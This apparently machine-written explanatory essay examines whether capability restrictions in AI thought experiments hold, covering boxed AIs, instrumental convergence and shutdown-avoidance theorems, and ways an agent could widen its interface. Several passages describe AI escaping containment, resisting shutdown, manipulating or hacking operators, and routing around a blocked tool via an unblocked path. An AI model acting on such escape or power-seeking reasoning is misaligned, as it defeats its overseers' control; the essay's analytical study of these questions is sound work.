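# Whether the capability restrictions in AI thought experiments are stable

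## What is a restricted-capability thought experiment, and what is the objection to it?

In a restricted-capability thought experiment, an AI lacks some ability but is usually very capable otherwise, so that readers can examine the danger from the abilities it still has. The AI may lack a robot body, an internet connection, a way of producing output, or computing power beyond a fixed amount. Writers on AI risk use these cases to argue over whether anyone could keep control of a machine much more intelligent than its makers. A common objection is that the restriction would not last, because a capable AI with a goal would try to get whatever it lacked.

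One of the simplest examples comes from *isolated ai with no chat whatsoever*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong. In this thought experiment, someone builds a superintelligent AI, one that far exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking, and runs it on a computer with no screen, speaker or network connection. The question is whether the AI might still get out or do harm.

Commenters disagreed about what the case was good for. Several wondered why anyone would build an AI and then never communicate with it. One answered that the case tests an upper bound, because an AI that could get out of this computer could get out of any looser arrangement, including every arrangement in which people talk to it. Another thought that a sealed lead box at the bottom of the ocean would presumably hold the AI, and that the hard problem is to contain an AI while getting anything useful out of it.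 A reader who decides that the AI would escape therefore learns more about containment in general than one who decides that it would stay put, since hardly anybody wants an AI that is sealed off completely. Neither reader can conclude, without more argument, that an AI with no outputs on the day it starts will always be harmless, because the story describes the computer at only one moment.

### Thought experiments, agents and interfaces

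According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996), a person conducting a thought experiment imagines a situation, lets it run, sees what happens and draws a conclusion. The Roman poet Lucretius, for example, imagined throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. If the spear flies through, that was not the edge, and if it bounces back, something beyond must have stopped it, so he concluded that space has no edge. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) adds an earlier part, the proposition that motivates the story. For the isolated computer, the proposition might be that an AI without outputs is safe.

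A critic can attack the set-up of a thought experiment, attack the inference from it, or tell the same story with a different outcome. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has only ever seen black, white and grey, and who learns something new when she sees a red tomato. Daniel Dennett replied with a Mary who is handed a bright blue banana and spots the trick at once, because she already knows what a banana should look like to her. The objection to restricted AI cases is of the same kind as Dennett's reply. The objector accepts the set-up at the start but argues that the AI would change it as the story continues.

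That only happens if the AI is an agent. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines artificial agents, very roughly, as AI systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that behave in whatever ways they believe will best achieve those goals. An agent values its final goals for their own sake and pursues instrumental goals because they help it achieve other goals. For example, a robot that wants to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, whether or not it values being on for its own sake. The thesis of instrumental convergence holds that some instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, serve a wide range of final goals. A critic who accepts this thesis can raise the objection without knowing a particular AI's final goals.

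An agent's interface consists of the sensors through which it receives information and the actuators through which it acts. In *Interface-bound agents #2*, the blogger billjackson7 describes how sensors turn physical quantities into signals, an input channel carries the signals in, an output channel carries commands out, and actuators turn the commands into physical effects. However powerful the processing between input and output, the agent's reachable set (what it can bring about from where it starts) still depends on its sensors, channels and actuators.

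*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses locked-in syndrome as a human example of intelligence without a way to act. A person with the syndrome may be very intelligent but has no "affordances", the paper's word for the actions open to an agent. The isolated computer is meant to be a machine in that condition.

### Four kinds of missing ability

The abilities that authors remove are of different sorts, and an agent would have to go about getting them in different ways.

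An AI may be restricted because it lacks a skill or the knowledge that skill requires. One LessWrong commenter proposed a chess-playing AI that improves itself without limit but models only chess. It wouldn't try to break out of its computer, even with no barrier to stop it, because it doesn't know that computers exist.

A missing permission or tool limits an AI's access. The same commenter imagined an AI running on a cloud server whose security software stops it from sending email or requesting web pages, even though the AI might know how to write an email.

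Physical means are anything that moves matter, such as bodies, robot arms and laboratories. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It's website about the dangers of superintelligence, discusses the common idea that software without a body can't do much to the physical world.

Last, an AI may be short of a resource such as computing power, money, energy or time. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) reconstructs an argument of this type by Blake Richards and others. They argue that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it would depend on people to supply its energy and chips and build its data centres, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen.

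These categories overlap. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) groups several of them under control, defined as the set of actions an agent can execute under its current permissions, tools, physical access and institutional authorisations. Luuk treats intelligence and knowledge separately from control, and holds resources fixed when comparing agents. An agent's knowledge starts as whatever it can read with its initial access. If it hacks its way to more, Luuk counts the hacking as a gain in control, which then expands its knowledge. So if an AI doesn't know chemistry because nobody gave it a chemistry book, it lacks the skill because it lacks a permission.

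The AI on the isolated computer lacks a tool (the network) and physical means (the screen and the speaker). It has all its skills and the machine's computing power, but no obvious way to get more computing power.

### Three meanings of "the AI cannot do X"

The LessWrong post says that the computer has no conventional means of output. It does not say how long this restriction lasts or why it exists, and these details matter more than the kind of ability.

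Read literally, this is a **starting restriction**: the agent lacks the ability at the outset, and the author doesn't say whether that changes. The objection is then a prediction about what happens later, and nothing in the description contradicts it. If the prediction is right, a conclusion about the AI's first hour still stands, but a conclusion about its tenth year needs an argument that the author hasn't given. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* reasons this way about an AI that wants to preserve itself but lacks the intelligence and affordances to disempower people. The AI might strike a deal with them that benefits both sides, but the deal would probably hold only until the AI acquired the capabilities it needed for a takeover.

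The commenter with the lead box added an **enforced restriction** to the case, meaning something in the story that keeps the agent from getting the ability. Authors outside AI do this too, sometimes in passing. When the physicist Erwin Schrödinger shut an imaginary cat in a steel chamber with a flask of poison, he added in parentheses that the apparatus must be secured against interference by the cat. Otherwise, the cat could knock the flask over, and the outcome would no longer depend only on the decay of an atom.

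*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) gives a fuller AI example. Emma is a whole-brain emulation, a software copy of an ordinary person's mind, and an imaginary company confines her to its research centre and to virtual environments. She wants to leave, but when she tries, security measures stop her immediately and decisively. Her attempts become rare, though the measures stay in place around the clock. An objector can't just point out that Emma would want to get out, because that is already part of the example. The objector has to explain how she gets past the security measures or, in the other case, how the AI gets past the lead and the water.

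In a **restriction by assumption**, the author stipulates that the agent lacks the ability throughout and gives no mechanism. For the isolated computer, the author would write, "Suppose that nothing the AI does ever affects anything outside the machine." Physicists routinely make assumptions like this. Simon Stevin, for example, worked out how a chain would lie across two frictionless slopes, and it would be odd to object that friction always comes back.

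Since the author has ruled out an escape, the objector can only argue that the thought experiment may be irrelevant. On this view, no such machine could exist for long, so whatever is true of it may not be true of any AI that people build. The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes had a similar worry about stories in which people split like amoebas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thought that such stories often leave out the experiment's background conditions, and that we wouldn't know what to say if we met such a person.

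### The objection in premises

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gives an early version of the objection. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines, by rules or physically, and use their results safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical." He asked readers to imagine being locked in their house, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of their own time, he argued, they would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. At that ratio, one of the prisoner's years takes about half a minute of the masters' time. Vinge's prisoner can communicate with the outside, however, while the AI on the isolated computer cannot.

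Later writers respond the same way to objections about other missing abilities. *If Anyone Builds It* replies to the objection that an AI lacks a body by saying that it could pay, blackmail, trick or simply ask people to help it, as crime bosses have run their organizations from prison. It could also take over robots by hacking or social engineering. Swoboda and colleagues reply to the argument that an AI would depend on humans by saying that a superintelligence would probably find ways to acquire resources without human help, for example by trading on financial markets or exploiting unknown software flaws.

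With X for the missing ability, the reasoning common to these replies runs as follows:

1. The agent's goal would be better served if the agent had X.
2. The agent can see this.
3. A path leads from what the agent already has to X.
4. The path is worth its cost to the agent.
5. Therefore the agent takes the path, and the restriction soon fails.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread described a scenario that fits every premise. An AI interacts with the world only through a chessboard and wants to win. It would win more often if its opponents cooperated (premise 1). It could learn this by inferring information about its opponents from their moves until it had a model of the world they live in (premise 2). It could then encode a message in its own moves, offering to help any human who would let it win (premise 3). Someone who wants to be king of the world accepts. The AI may have to play a few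 inferior moves to communicate the offer, but it wins every game after that (premise 4).

Premises 1 and 4 are easy to confuse. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent would pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it, because Thorstad also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. The downsides considered in premise 4 therefore have to include harm to everything else the agent values, as well as time and effort. For the AI on the isolated computer, those downsides might be close to zero. One commenter expected that an AI with nothing better to do would pursue even improbable escapes "ferociously".

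Premise 3 allows the agent to get X in several steps. The hypothesis that billjackson7 calls "recursive privilege escalation" is that an arbitrarily intelligent agent with a narrow interface can generally widen it, use the wider interface to widen it again, and so on. But the agent must be able to find and follow the path, and "soon" in the conclusion means the path can't be too long. Vinge infers "soon" from the prisoner's speed of thought.

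### Two replies

Defenders of restricted cases can deny that there is a path around the restriction. Luuk calls the opposite assumption the "Universal Exploitability Premise". It holds that every sufficiently complex system contains some flaw that leads to critical authority, and that a superintelligent agent will find it. Luuk concedes that if the premise is true, safety by restricting control is ultimately futile, and the only hope left is alignment, or giving the AI goals that people would want it to have. But Luuk denies that the premise follows from superintelligence. To get through quickly, the agent must locate a flaw, obtain the information and the means of action to exploit it, and act before anyone mounts countermeasures. Luuk argues that whether it can do each of these is an empirical fact about a particular system. This reply suits an author who has described an enforced restriction,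 because there is then a particular system to examine.

The other reply is that the restriction might fail, but that this doesn't matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Sheldon Krimsky's remark that "an imaginary experiment should be judged on its specific purpose", and some purposes don't need the restriction to last. Emma's story is meant to show that confining an innocent person wrongs her, and her confinement wronged her even though the company eventually released her. The reply applies even more easily to the commenter who wanted an upper bound on containment, because the AI's escape from the isolated computer would answer the question.

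## Would an agent want the ability it was denied?

Premise 1 of the objection is that the missing ability X would serve the agent's goal, and premise 4 is that the benefits of X would outweigh the drawbacks of getting it. Critics of restricted cases usually support both premises with instrumental convergence, because they often don't know the AI's final goal. Since 2008 that thesis has grown from an informal argument into a set of theorems, which support one of the premises better than the other.

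*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Its opening example, quoted in *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), is a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers take special precautions, Omohundro expects the robot to resist being turned off, to break into other machines and copy itself, and to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody programmed it to do these things, but they would help it win at chess. The robot has to know enough about the world to see what it is missing, so the LessWrong commenter's chess AI, which doesn't know that computers exist, would do none of them.

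*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states the idea as a general thesis. Bostrom's list of convergent goals includes staying in existence, keeping one's final goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Each of these would help an agent succeed across a wide range of final goals and situations, so Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom also defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If so, nobody can infer an AI's final goal from its intelligence alone.

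Most of the later dispute is about the words "and so". The thesis moves from what would help an agent, as in premise 1, to what the agent will do, which also requires premise 4. It also needs an account of what helping is, a topic sometimes called promotionalism. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument depends on what it means to "promote" a goal. The formal work mostly uses expected utility, the average of how good the possible results are for the agent, weighted by their probabilities. On this account, X helps an agent if having X raises the highest expected utility it can get.

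### Tarsney's decision trees

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. The agent chooses the branch at some points, chance determines it at others, and every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent would do at every choice, so each strategy produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. Tarsney compares two situations by comparing the sets of lotteries available to the agent in each.

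Tarsney then gives the agent a random utility function, to represent our ignorance of its goals. The function assigns every outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the random draw has to meet three conditions. It can't favour any outcome over another, so swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives an equally likely function. It can't rule out any range of utilities. And the probability that every outcome gets the same utility must be zero, since a system with no preferences would hardly count as an agent. The agent maximises expected utility and picks at random when options tie.

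The simplest way for situation A to give an agent more power than situation B is **inclusion**, where A offers every lottery that B offers and at least one more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is then more likely to choose A than B. This is because the agent can ignore the extra lottery, and some of the utility functions that could be drawn rank it above everything in B. A isn't certain to be chosen, though, because an agent whose favourite lottery is already in B has no reason to prefer either situation.

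**Interiority**, a more demanding condition, requires every lottery in B to lie strictly inside the set that A offers. The agent could then take any lottery in B, shift a little probability from any outcome to any other, and still have a lottery that A offers. Tarsney proves that a random agent then chooses A with probability 1. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others can improve on the best lottery in B by moving some probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may increase power in this way, though the claim that they help with every possible end involves "quite a bit of idealization".

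An agent that gets X for free satisfies inclusion almost by definition, since it can leave X unused and do whatever it did before. But most choices involve trade-offs. Suppose an agent faces three outcomes and can choose either a "veto", which removes one outcome and leaves an even chance of the other two, or a "boost", which raises one outcome's probability to 3/5 and leaves 1/5 for each of the others. If the agent values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0, the veto is better because it gives an expected utility of 1 rather than 4/5. If it values only one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, the boost is better, with an expected utility of 3/5 rather than 1/2. Tarsney uses pairs like this to prove that no complete ranking of situations can predict which one a random agent will tend to choose, unless we know more about where its goals come from. A free ability involves no such trade-off, so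 the case for convergence is strongest there.

### What one more ability is worth

Suppose that an agent can secure outcome 1 or outcome 2 without X, and can also secure outcome 3 with it. Suppose too that the agent's utilities for the three outcomes are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, an assumption that Tarsney mentions but leaves for future work. Each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so one agent in three gains from X. The rest are indifferent, because they can already get their favourite without it. If the indifferent agents decide by tossing a coin, half of them also take X, so two agents in three choose it overall.

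Now suppose taking X reduces the agent's utility by *c*. The agent takes X only if outcome 3 beats the better of the other two by more than *c*. If outcome 3 has utility *u*, the chance that both of the others fall below *u* − *c* is (*u* − *c*)². Integrating this from *u* = *c* to *u* = 1 gives the share of agents that take X, (1 − *c*)³/3. This is about 24% when *c* is 0.1 and about 4% when *c* is 0.5. Even a tiny *c* halves the share that takes X, from two-thirds to one-third, because agents who were indifferent no longer take it.

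More agents would want an all-purpose resource. Suppose the agent can aim at any of the three outcomes, gets it with probability 0.5, and otherwise gets one of the other two with equal probability. The resource raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9, so the agent gains 0.4 times the difference between the utility of its favourite outcome and the average utility of the other two. This gain is positive for every agent that prefers some outcomes to others, so all of them would take the resource if it required no sacrifice. With the same uniform utilities, the shares that would make a sacrifice to get it are as follows.

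| Cost | Would pay for outcome 3 | Would pay for the all-purpose resource |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 33% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 24% | 72% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0% |

No agent would give up 0.5 for the resource, because it is never worth more than 0.4. Showing that an ability would help every agent therefore doesn't show that any agent would go to much trouble to get it. And an ability that is useless to most agents may be very valuable to a few.

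Agents may also have to take risks to get X. Tarsney points out that if X increases power in the sense of interiority, any agent with a preference will accept a small enough chance of a bad outcome to get it, though how small depends on the agent. Suppose that operators will shut the agent down if they catch it going after the all-purpose resource, and that it values shutdown at 0. If it values its favourite outcome at 1 and the others at 0, it will accept up to a 44% chance of being caught. If it values the others at 0.9, it will accept only about 4%, because the other outcomes are nearly as good for it as its favourite.

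### Rooms, shutdown and spare resources

Tarsney's agent cares only about the final outcome. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) had already proved related theorems about agents that collect rewards along the way. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each, with a discount rate that determines how much later rewards count.

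One of their environments has only a few states. The agent's first move takes it to a room on the left, a room on the right or permanent shutdown, and it can never go back. Past the entrance, each room has an upper and a lower state. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either state or move between them. The left-hand room is the same, except that the agent can't stay in the upper state and has to return to the lower one.

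Suppose some assignment of rewards makes going left best. If we swap each left-hand state's reward with the reward of its counterpart on the right, going right becomes best, because the agent can do there whatever it would have done on the left. So every reward function that favours the left has a partner that favours the right. The reverse isn't true, since the right-hand room also lets the agent stay in the upper state. In this sense "most" reward functions favour the room with more options, whatever the discount rate.

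Turner and colleagues prove a similar result about shutdown for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. In the small environment, such an agent could settle permanently in shutdown, in the lower state on the left or in either state on the right. If the rewards are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, the probability that shutdown is the best place to settle is at most one in four. The theorem also applies to the video game Pac-Man, where most reward functions would lead such an agent to avoid dying immediately, even though few of them resemble the game's scoring.

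In a restricted case, having X corresponds to being in the room with more options. How many agents would want X depends on how many options it adds. If X opened eight new outcomes in the earlier example instead of one, four agents in five would gain from it, and about 63% would still want it if getting it meant giving up 0.1. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reports a similar general result, that as the power at stake grows, so does the proportion of parameter settings that lead an agent to seek it. On this reasoning, more agents would want an internet connection, which opens up many different activities, than a robot arm that can only stack boxes. But Turner and colleagues also describe an environment where seeking power is a detour for most reward functions, so going where there are the most options isn't always best for an agent.

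Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model resources directly by dividing a universe into regions, where an agent's resources determine what it can do in each. Suppose that the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, that taking resources from it yields at least as much as it uses up, and that those resources allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could otherwise achieve. Then every optimal strategy takes something from that region. This remains true if the agent does care about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than anything it could lose there. In their toy "Bit Universe", an agent wants as many bits as possible to be 1. It can burn a bit to get a unit of energy, and use a unit to flip another bit. If there are enough zeros elsewhere, the agent burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region that it doesn't care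 about. Under the theorem, the answer to premise 4 can be calculated, but it depends heavily on the condition that taking the resources yields at least as much as it uses up.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, thinks the case where an ability takes nothing to acquire is too easy, because what matters is whether an agent would rationally pursue the ability. Such an ability is always useful, but so are free birthday candles, and nobody concludes that superintelligent AIs will collect those. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow isn't at all likely to try to become one, because the time it would take is worth more to Gallow than the money. An AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to develop advanced technology first, since that would delay the milk.

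Tarsney replies that the theorems also bear on choices where getting X means giving something up, because an agent that strictly prefers to have X would give up something for it. The table supports both positions, because some agents do give something up, but their number falls quickly as the required sacrifice grows.

A defender of convergence might add that a superintelligence could get most things with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes there are few is assuming something about the agent's desires. This reply is convincing when the agent would dislike the means of getting X, such as deceiving people, but less so when the only drawback is delay. If one agent can get X in a minute and another needs a year, the faster agent loses less time for its main task, whatever that is.

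Gallow also objects that the agent in the worked example cares only which outcome it gets, while a real agent might also care how it gets there. An AI that wants to calculate the digits of pi, for example, may not want to take time off to seize resources. Gallow therefore treats "outcome 1 without X" and "outcome 1 after getting X" as different outcomes, each with its own utility. Gallow proves that random desires are then equally likely to favour either act in a single choice between two.

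A bias returns if the agent has more choices to make later. Gallow finds that random desires favour acts that lead to more choices. In the worked example, three of the five possible results now involve getting X, so 60% of agents take it when they give up nothing for it. The other 40% would rather not have it, whereas before they were indifferent. If the agent could already secure ten outcomes instead of two, only about 52% would take X. This is a problem for the objection, because the AIs in restricted cases are usually very capable in other ways, and one more narrow ability adds little to what they can do.

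Agents with random desires are also biased towards keeping those desires, which was on Bostrom's list, and towards acts that leave less to chance. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or technology. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow wrote that plans for seeking power are favoured because they offer more choices but disfavoured because they are less predictable, and that it was hard to know which effect would be larger. The shape of the decision tree matters a great deal. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. Other things being equal, an agent that picks a plan at the outset and sticks to it is much more likely to play, because most of the possible plans start with playing.

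Thorstad raises a related problem for Turner and colleagues' way of counting by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there over entering either room. If that conclusion is right, there is an easy way to make AIs harmless. But if we reject it because a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, we can no longer infer much about shutdown from its being a single state.

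The calculation with eight new outcomes is open to the same criticism. If they are eight ways of counting sheep and the agent values them all equally, they count as one, and the share of agents that gains from X falls from four in five to one in three. Tarsney's result about interiority avoids this problem because it holds for every agent that prefers some outcome to another and doesn't depend on counting reward functions. The case that an agent would want an ability is therefore stronger if the ability makes it better at everything than if it only adds to the number of things the agent can do.

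Thorstad also doubts that facts about most reward functions tell us much about a given agent. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of reassigning those values among the four acts would rank a crime highest, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been a criminal. Developers likewise shape an AI's goals through training rather than picking them at random. Turner and colleagues accept part of this point. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad forms of power-seeking.

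### How much does the objection need?

Gallow and Thorstad argue against the claim that AI is likely to cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad's main target is "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue some goal so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar distinction with the example of a nation-state, which may seek power without obliterating all its competitors, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

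The objection to restricted cases needs much less than this, because the agent only has to pursue one ability. Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, but does hope for a salary every month. If an AI wants an internet connection about as much as Thorstad wants to be paid, and can get one by asking, then a thought experiment can't safely rely on its staying offline. If it would have to deceive its operators or break into a server to get one, the bank robbery is the better comparison. So premise 4 depends on how the agent could get X as well as on how useful X would be.

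The theorems are also not enough to support the objection's conclusion that the restriction soon fails, because a bias of 60% or 67% among random agents is a poor basis for predicting what one particular agent will do. Clark concedes the same about an argument that AIs have reason to weaken human oversight, since knowing the direction of the effect but not its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

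Whether a modest probability is enough depends on the claim being tested. If an author concludes that an AI is safe because it lacks X, a 24% chance that it would make a sacrifice to get X is a serious problem. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. But the same 24% counts against a critic who claims that no capable AI would leave the restriction alone, because three agents in four wouldn't make the sacrifice.

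A thought experiment often specifies the agent's goals, so there is no need to guess them. An AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible could nearly always use more money, energy or computing power, but an AI that wants to deliver one quart of milk, and already has a way to do it, has little use for them. Clark argues directly from the goal in the case of shutdown. If a goal requires the system to keep running for some time, switching it off early makes success less likely, whatever the distribution of goals. A critic can likewise ask how the denied ability would help the agent achieve its stated goal and what the agent would lose by pursuing that ability.

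The author can also stipulate that the agent dislikes acquiring X. Tarsney allows that a strong enough aversion to power-seeking would outweigh any benefit, so no goal would be certain to attract every agent. But if we know nothing about the agent, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it, and agents may still tend towards power overall. An author who relies on an aversion therefore has to stipulate it.

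Tarsney expects convergence to predict behaviour best when agents have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. That chance would tempt most agents, whatever they wanted, unless their prospects were already very good or the downsides were very large. Convergence would predict much less in a world with many powerful actors, where seeking power is risky and may rule out, for instance, a quiet private life. A critic could argue that the AI would want a network connection as the first step towards near-absolute power, but the critic would then have to defend all the later steps too.

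None of these results shows that the agent can get X, because they all assume its options. Tarsney's decision trees already contain a branch to the more powerful situation, and in Turner and colleagues' environment both rooms are open. Turner and colleagues expect agents that maximise average reward to prevent people from deactivating them "if physically possible". Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe what a sufficiently powerful agent would do "assuming it could find some way to do it". They also acknowledge that their agent is more or less omniscient, so their model also assumes premise 2.

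Whether an agent can get an ability it lacks depends on its surroundings and its other abilities, not on how much it wants it. In Clark's terms, the value of weakening human oversight gives an AI an incentive only if some action would achieve this at a net benefit, and is otherwise a "regret". The AI on the isolated computer may have every reason to want a network connection, but it has only a regret if nothing it can do would bring one about.

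## Can an agent reach the missing ability from what it still has?

Premise 3 of the objection is that a path leads from what the agent already has to the missing ability X. Critics of restricted cases usually defend it by describing a path a clever agent might take. Computer scientists have studied the same problem since the 1970s, with users and files in place of AIs and robots. For some systems, they can prove whether a path exists.

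### The reachable set

An agent's reachable set contains every situation that some sequence of its actions could bring about from where it starts. Removing one action may leave the set unchanged, because another sequence may lead to the same situations. For example, security software stops the AI on a cloud server from sending email, but suppose the AI can save text to a shared folder and synchronise that folder with a computer outside the company. The diagram shows where a text could be and which actions move it.

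```
               email
  SERVER ------------------> OUTSIDE
     |                          ^
     | save                     | synchronise
     v                          |
  FOLDER -----------------------+
```

With email, the AI can get a text outside in one step. Without email, it needs two steps, but the reachable set still contains all three places. To keep the text in, the security software has to block at least one action on every path, for example email and synchronising. Stipulating that an AI "cannot send email" removes one action, but doesn't guarantee the outcome that its text stays inside the company.

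Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, describe what happened when the AI researcher Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable model to track down a stray scroll bar in a web app. The model opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool, built a page that reproduced the bug and set up a local web server to collect measurements. Willison hadn't forbidden any of this. But taking away an AI's screenshot tool in a thought experiment would restrict it very little if it could still write and run programs, because it could write a replacement.

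*Bounded AI might be viable* proposes limiting an AI along many dimensions at once, so that it is capable enough for the work people want from it and incapable enough elsewhere. The diagram shows why such limits are hard to set one at a time. Saving a file and synchronising a folder are both ordinary office tasks, and neither gets the text out on its own, but an AI that can do both can get it out.

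Under premise 3, the reachable set includes a situation in which the agent has X. X gives the agent new actions, so whatever X makes possible is reachable too. The set can also include situations that the agent is unlikely to reach. For example, anyone who can enter codes into a safe with a six-digit lock can reach the situation where the safe is open, because one of the million codes works. At one code every five seconds, finding it takes about a month on average. If the safe locks permanently after three wrong codes, the chance of opening it is three in a million, but the situation where it is open is still in the reachable set.

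### One skill can produce another

In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes six "cognitive superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI that wanted to take over the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of that chapter for an online reading group, explains what each would be used for. Each except strategizing could also directly supply some kind of missing ability.

| Superpower | What the AI would use it for | Missing ability it could supply |
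|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own intelligence | Skills |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals, overcoming opposition | None directly |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, getting support | Permissions, physical means |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure | Permissions, tools, resources |
| Technology research | Building weapons, surveillance and space transport | Physical means |
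| Economic productivity | Making money | Resources |

Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so an AI that hacks better than any single person may not have one. But an AI need not start with all six superpowers. One that was very good at AI research could build social skills for itself, and in Bostrom's takeover scenario, an AI that has become the main force behind its own improvement may develop every superpower it lacked.

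Members of the reading group applied the idea to a narrower case, an AI that can only buy and sell shares. One commenter thought it could still become dangerous by acquiring a large part of the world's assets and hiring people to do what it couldn't. Another replied that people would close the stock markets before they tolerated that, and would then make traders turn up in person and sign on paper. Both agreed that the AI could turn trading skill into money, but they disagreed about whether people would let it keep trading long enough to become dangerous.

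The computer scientist Ernest Davis raises a more general doubt in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom points out that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a spectacular gain in power. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to people as a person does to a mouse, and Davis asks what would follow if the comparison were more like an elephant to a mouse. He also argues that running faster only saves time, since a machine one-tenth as fast can do all the same things by taking ten times as long.

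That last point is correct if nothing else changes while the machines work, since speed then adds nothing to what they can eventually bring about. It is wrong if someone is trying to stop them. Suppose that operators find and repair every flaw within a day. A machine that needs three days to exploit a flaw will never get through, but one that is ten times as fast needs about seven hours and will.

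*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, makes a similar case with much larger numbers. AI scientists that thought a million times faster than people could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. MIRI concedes that thinking speed might not be what limits them. If a discovery requires a particle accelerator, they would have to wait for someone to build it, and people would find it easier to monitor them.

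MIRI also argues that one skill can lead to others even if intelligence isn't a single quantity. It cites the philosopher David Chalmers's version of the argument, in which systems build other systems that are better at programming than they are, and various reasoning abilities improve along with programming. MIRI leaves open whether the other abilities would keep up or lag far behind.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom shifts between meanings of "intelligence". If the word means being able to do nearly everything people can do mentally, the AI would very likely get all six superpowers. If it means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals, it is unclear why the AI would also be able to use language well, manipulate people or do scientific research. A commenter suggested in reply that a few underlying factors might account for most human reasoning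 ability, in which case improving them would help in every area.

MIRI's own example suggests that the conversion is likely to work when the AI can easily check its progress. People who want an AI that can see might give the problem of computer vision to a blind one, which could make headway because it is easy to observe whether a program is getting better at visual puzzles. An AI with no social skills and nobody to talk to has no comparable way of checking its progress at persuasion, though recorded conversations might help. The chess AI that models only chess can't start. So removing one skill does little to keep it from coming back if the AI can still write programs and test them.

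### Widening the interface

An AI that lacks a tool or a body has to widen its interface, and the hypothesis of recursive privilege escalation is that it can generally do so step by step. The hypothesis comes from an exploratory series of blog posts by billjackson7, who warns that some of the mathematics is probably wrong. The posts list four things the agent could improve: its sensors, input channel, output channel and actuators.

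An AI can improve its input and output channels more easily than its sensors and actuators. For example, an AI with a camera might recover sound from the tiny vibrations of objects in the picture, without new equipment and within the camera's limits. Improving sensors or actuators requires a physical change, by billjackson7's definition. An AI with a body could buy cameras and connect them. An AI without one would have to persuade a person to do so, who might agree because the cameras would be useful to them as well.

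The posts borrow an equation from control theory, the study of how to steer machines and processes:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

Here x is the state of the world, u is the agent's command, A describes how the world changes by itself, and B describes what the actuators do. Suppose the agent's only actuator is a motor that changes a cart's speed. At each step, the cart's new speed is its old speed plus the command, and its new position is its old position plus its old speed. No command changes the position directly, but if the cart starts at rest and the agent sends 1 and then −1, the cart ends up at rest one unit further along. The agent can therefore reach any whole-number position with whole-number commands.

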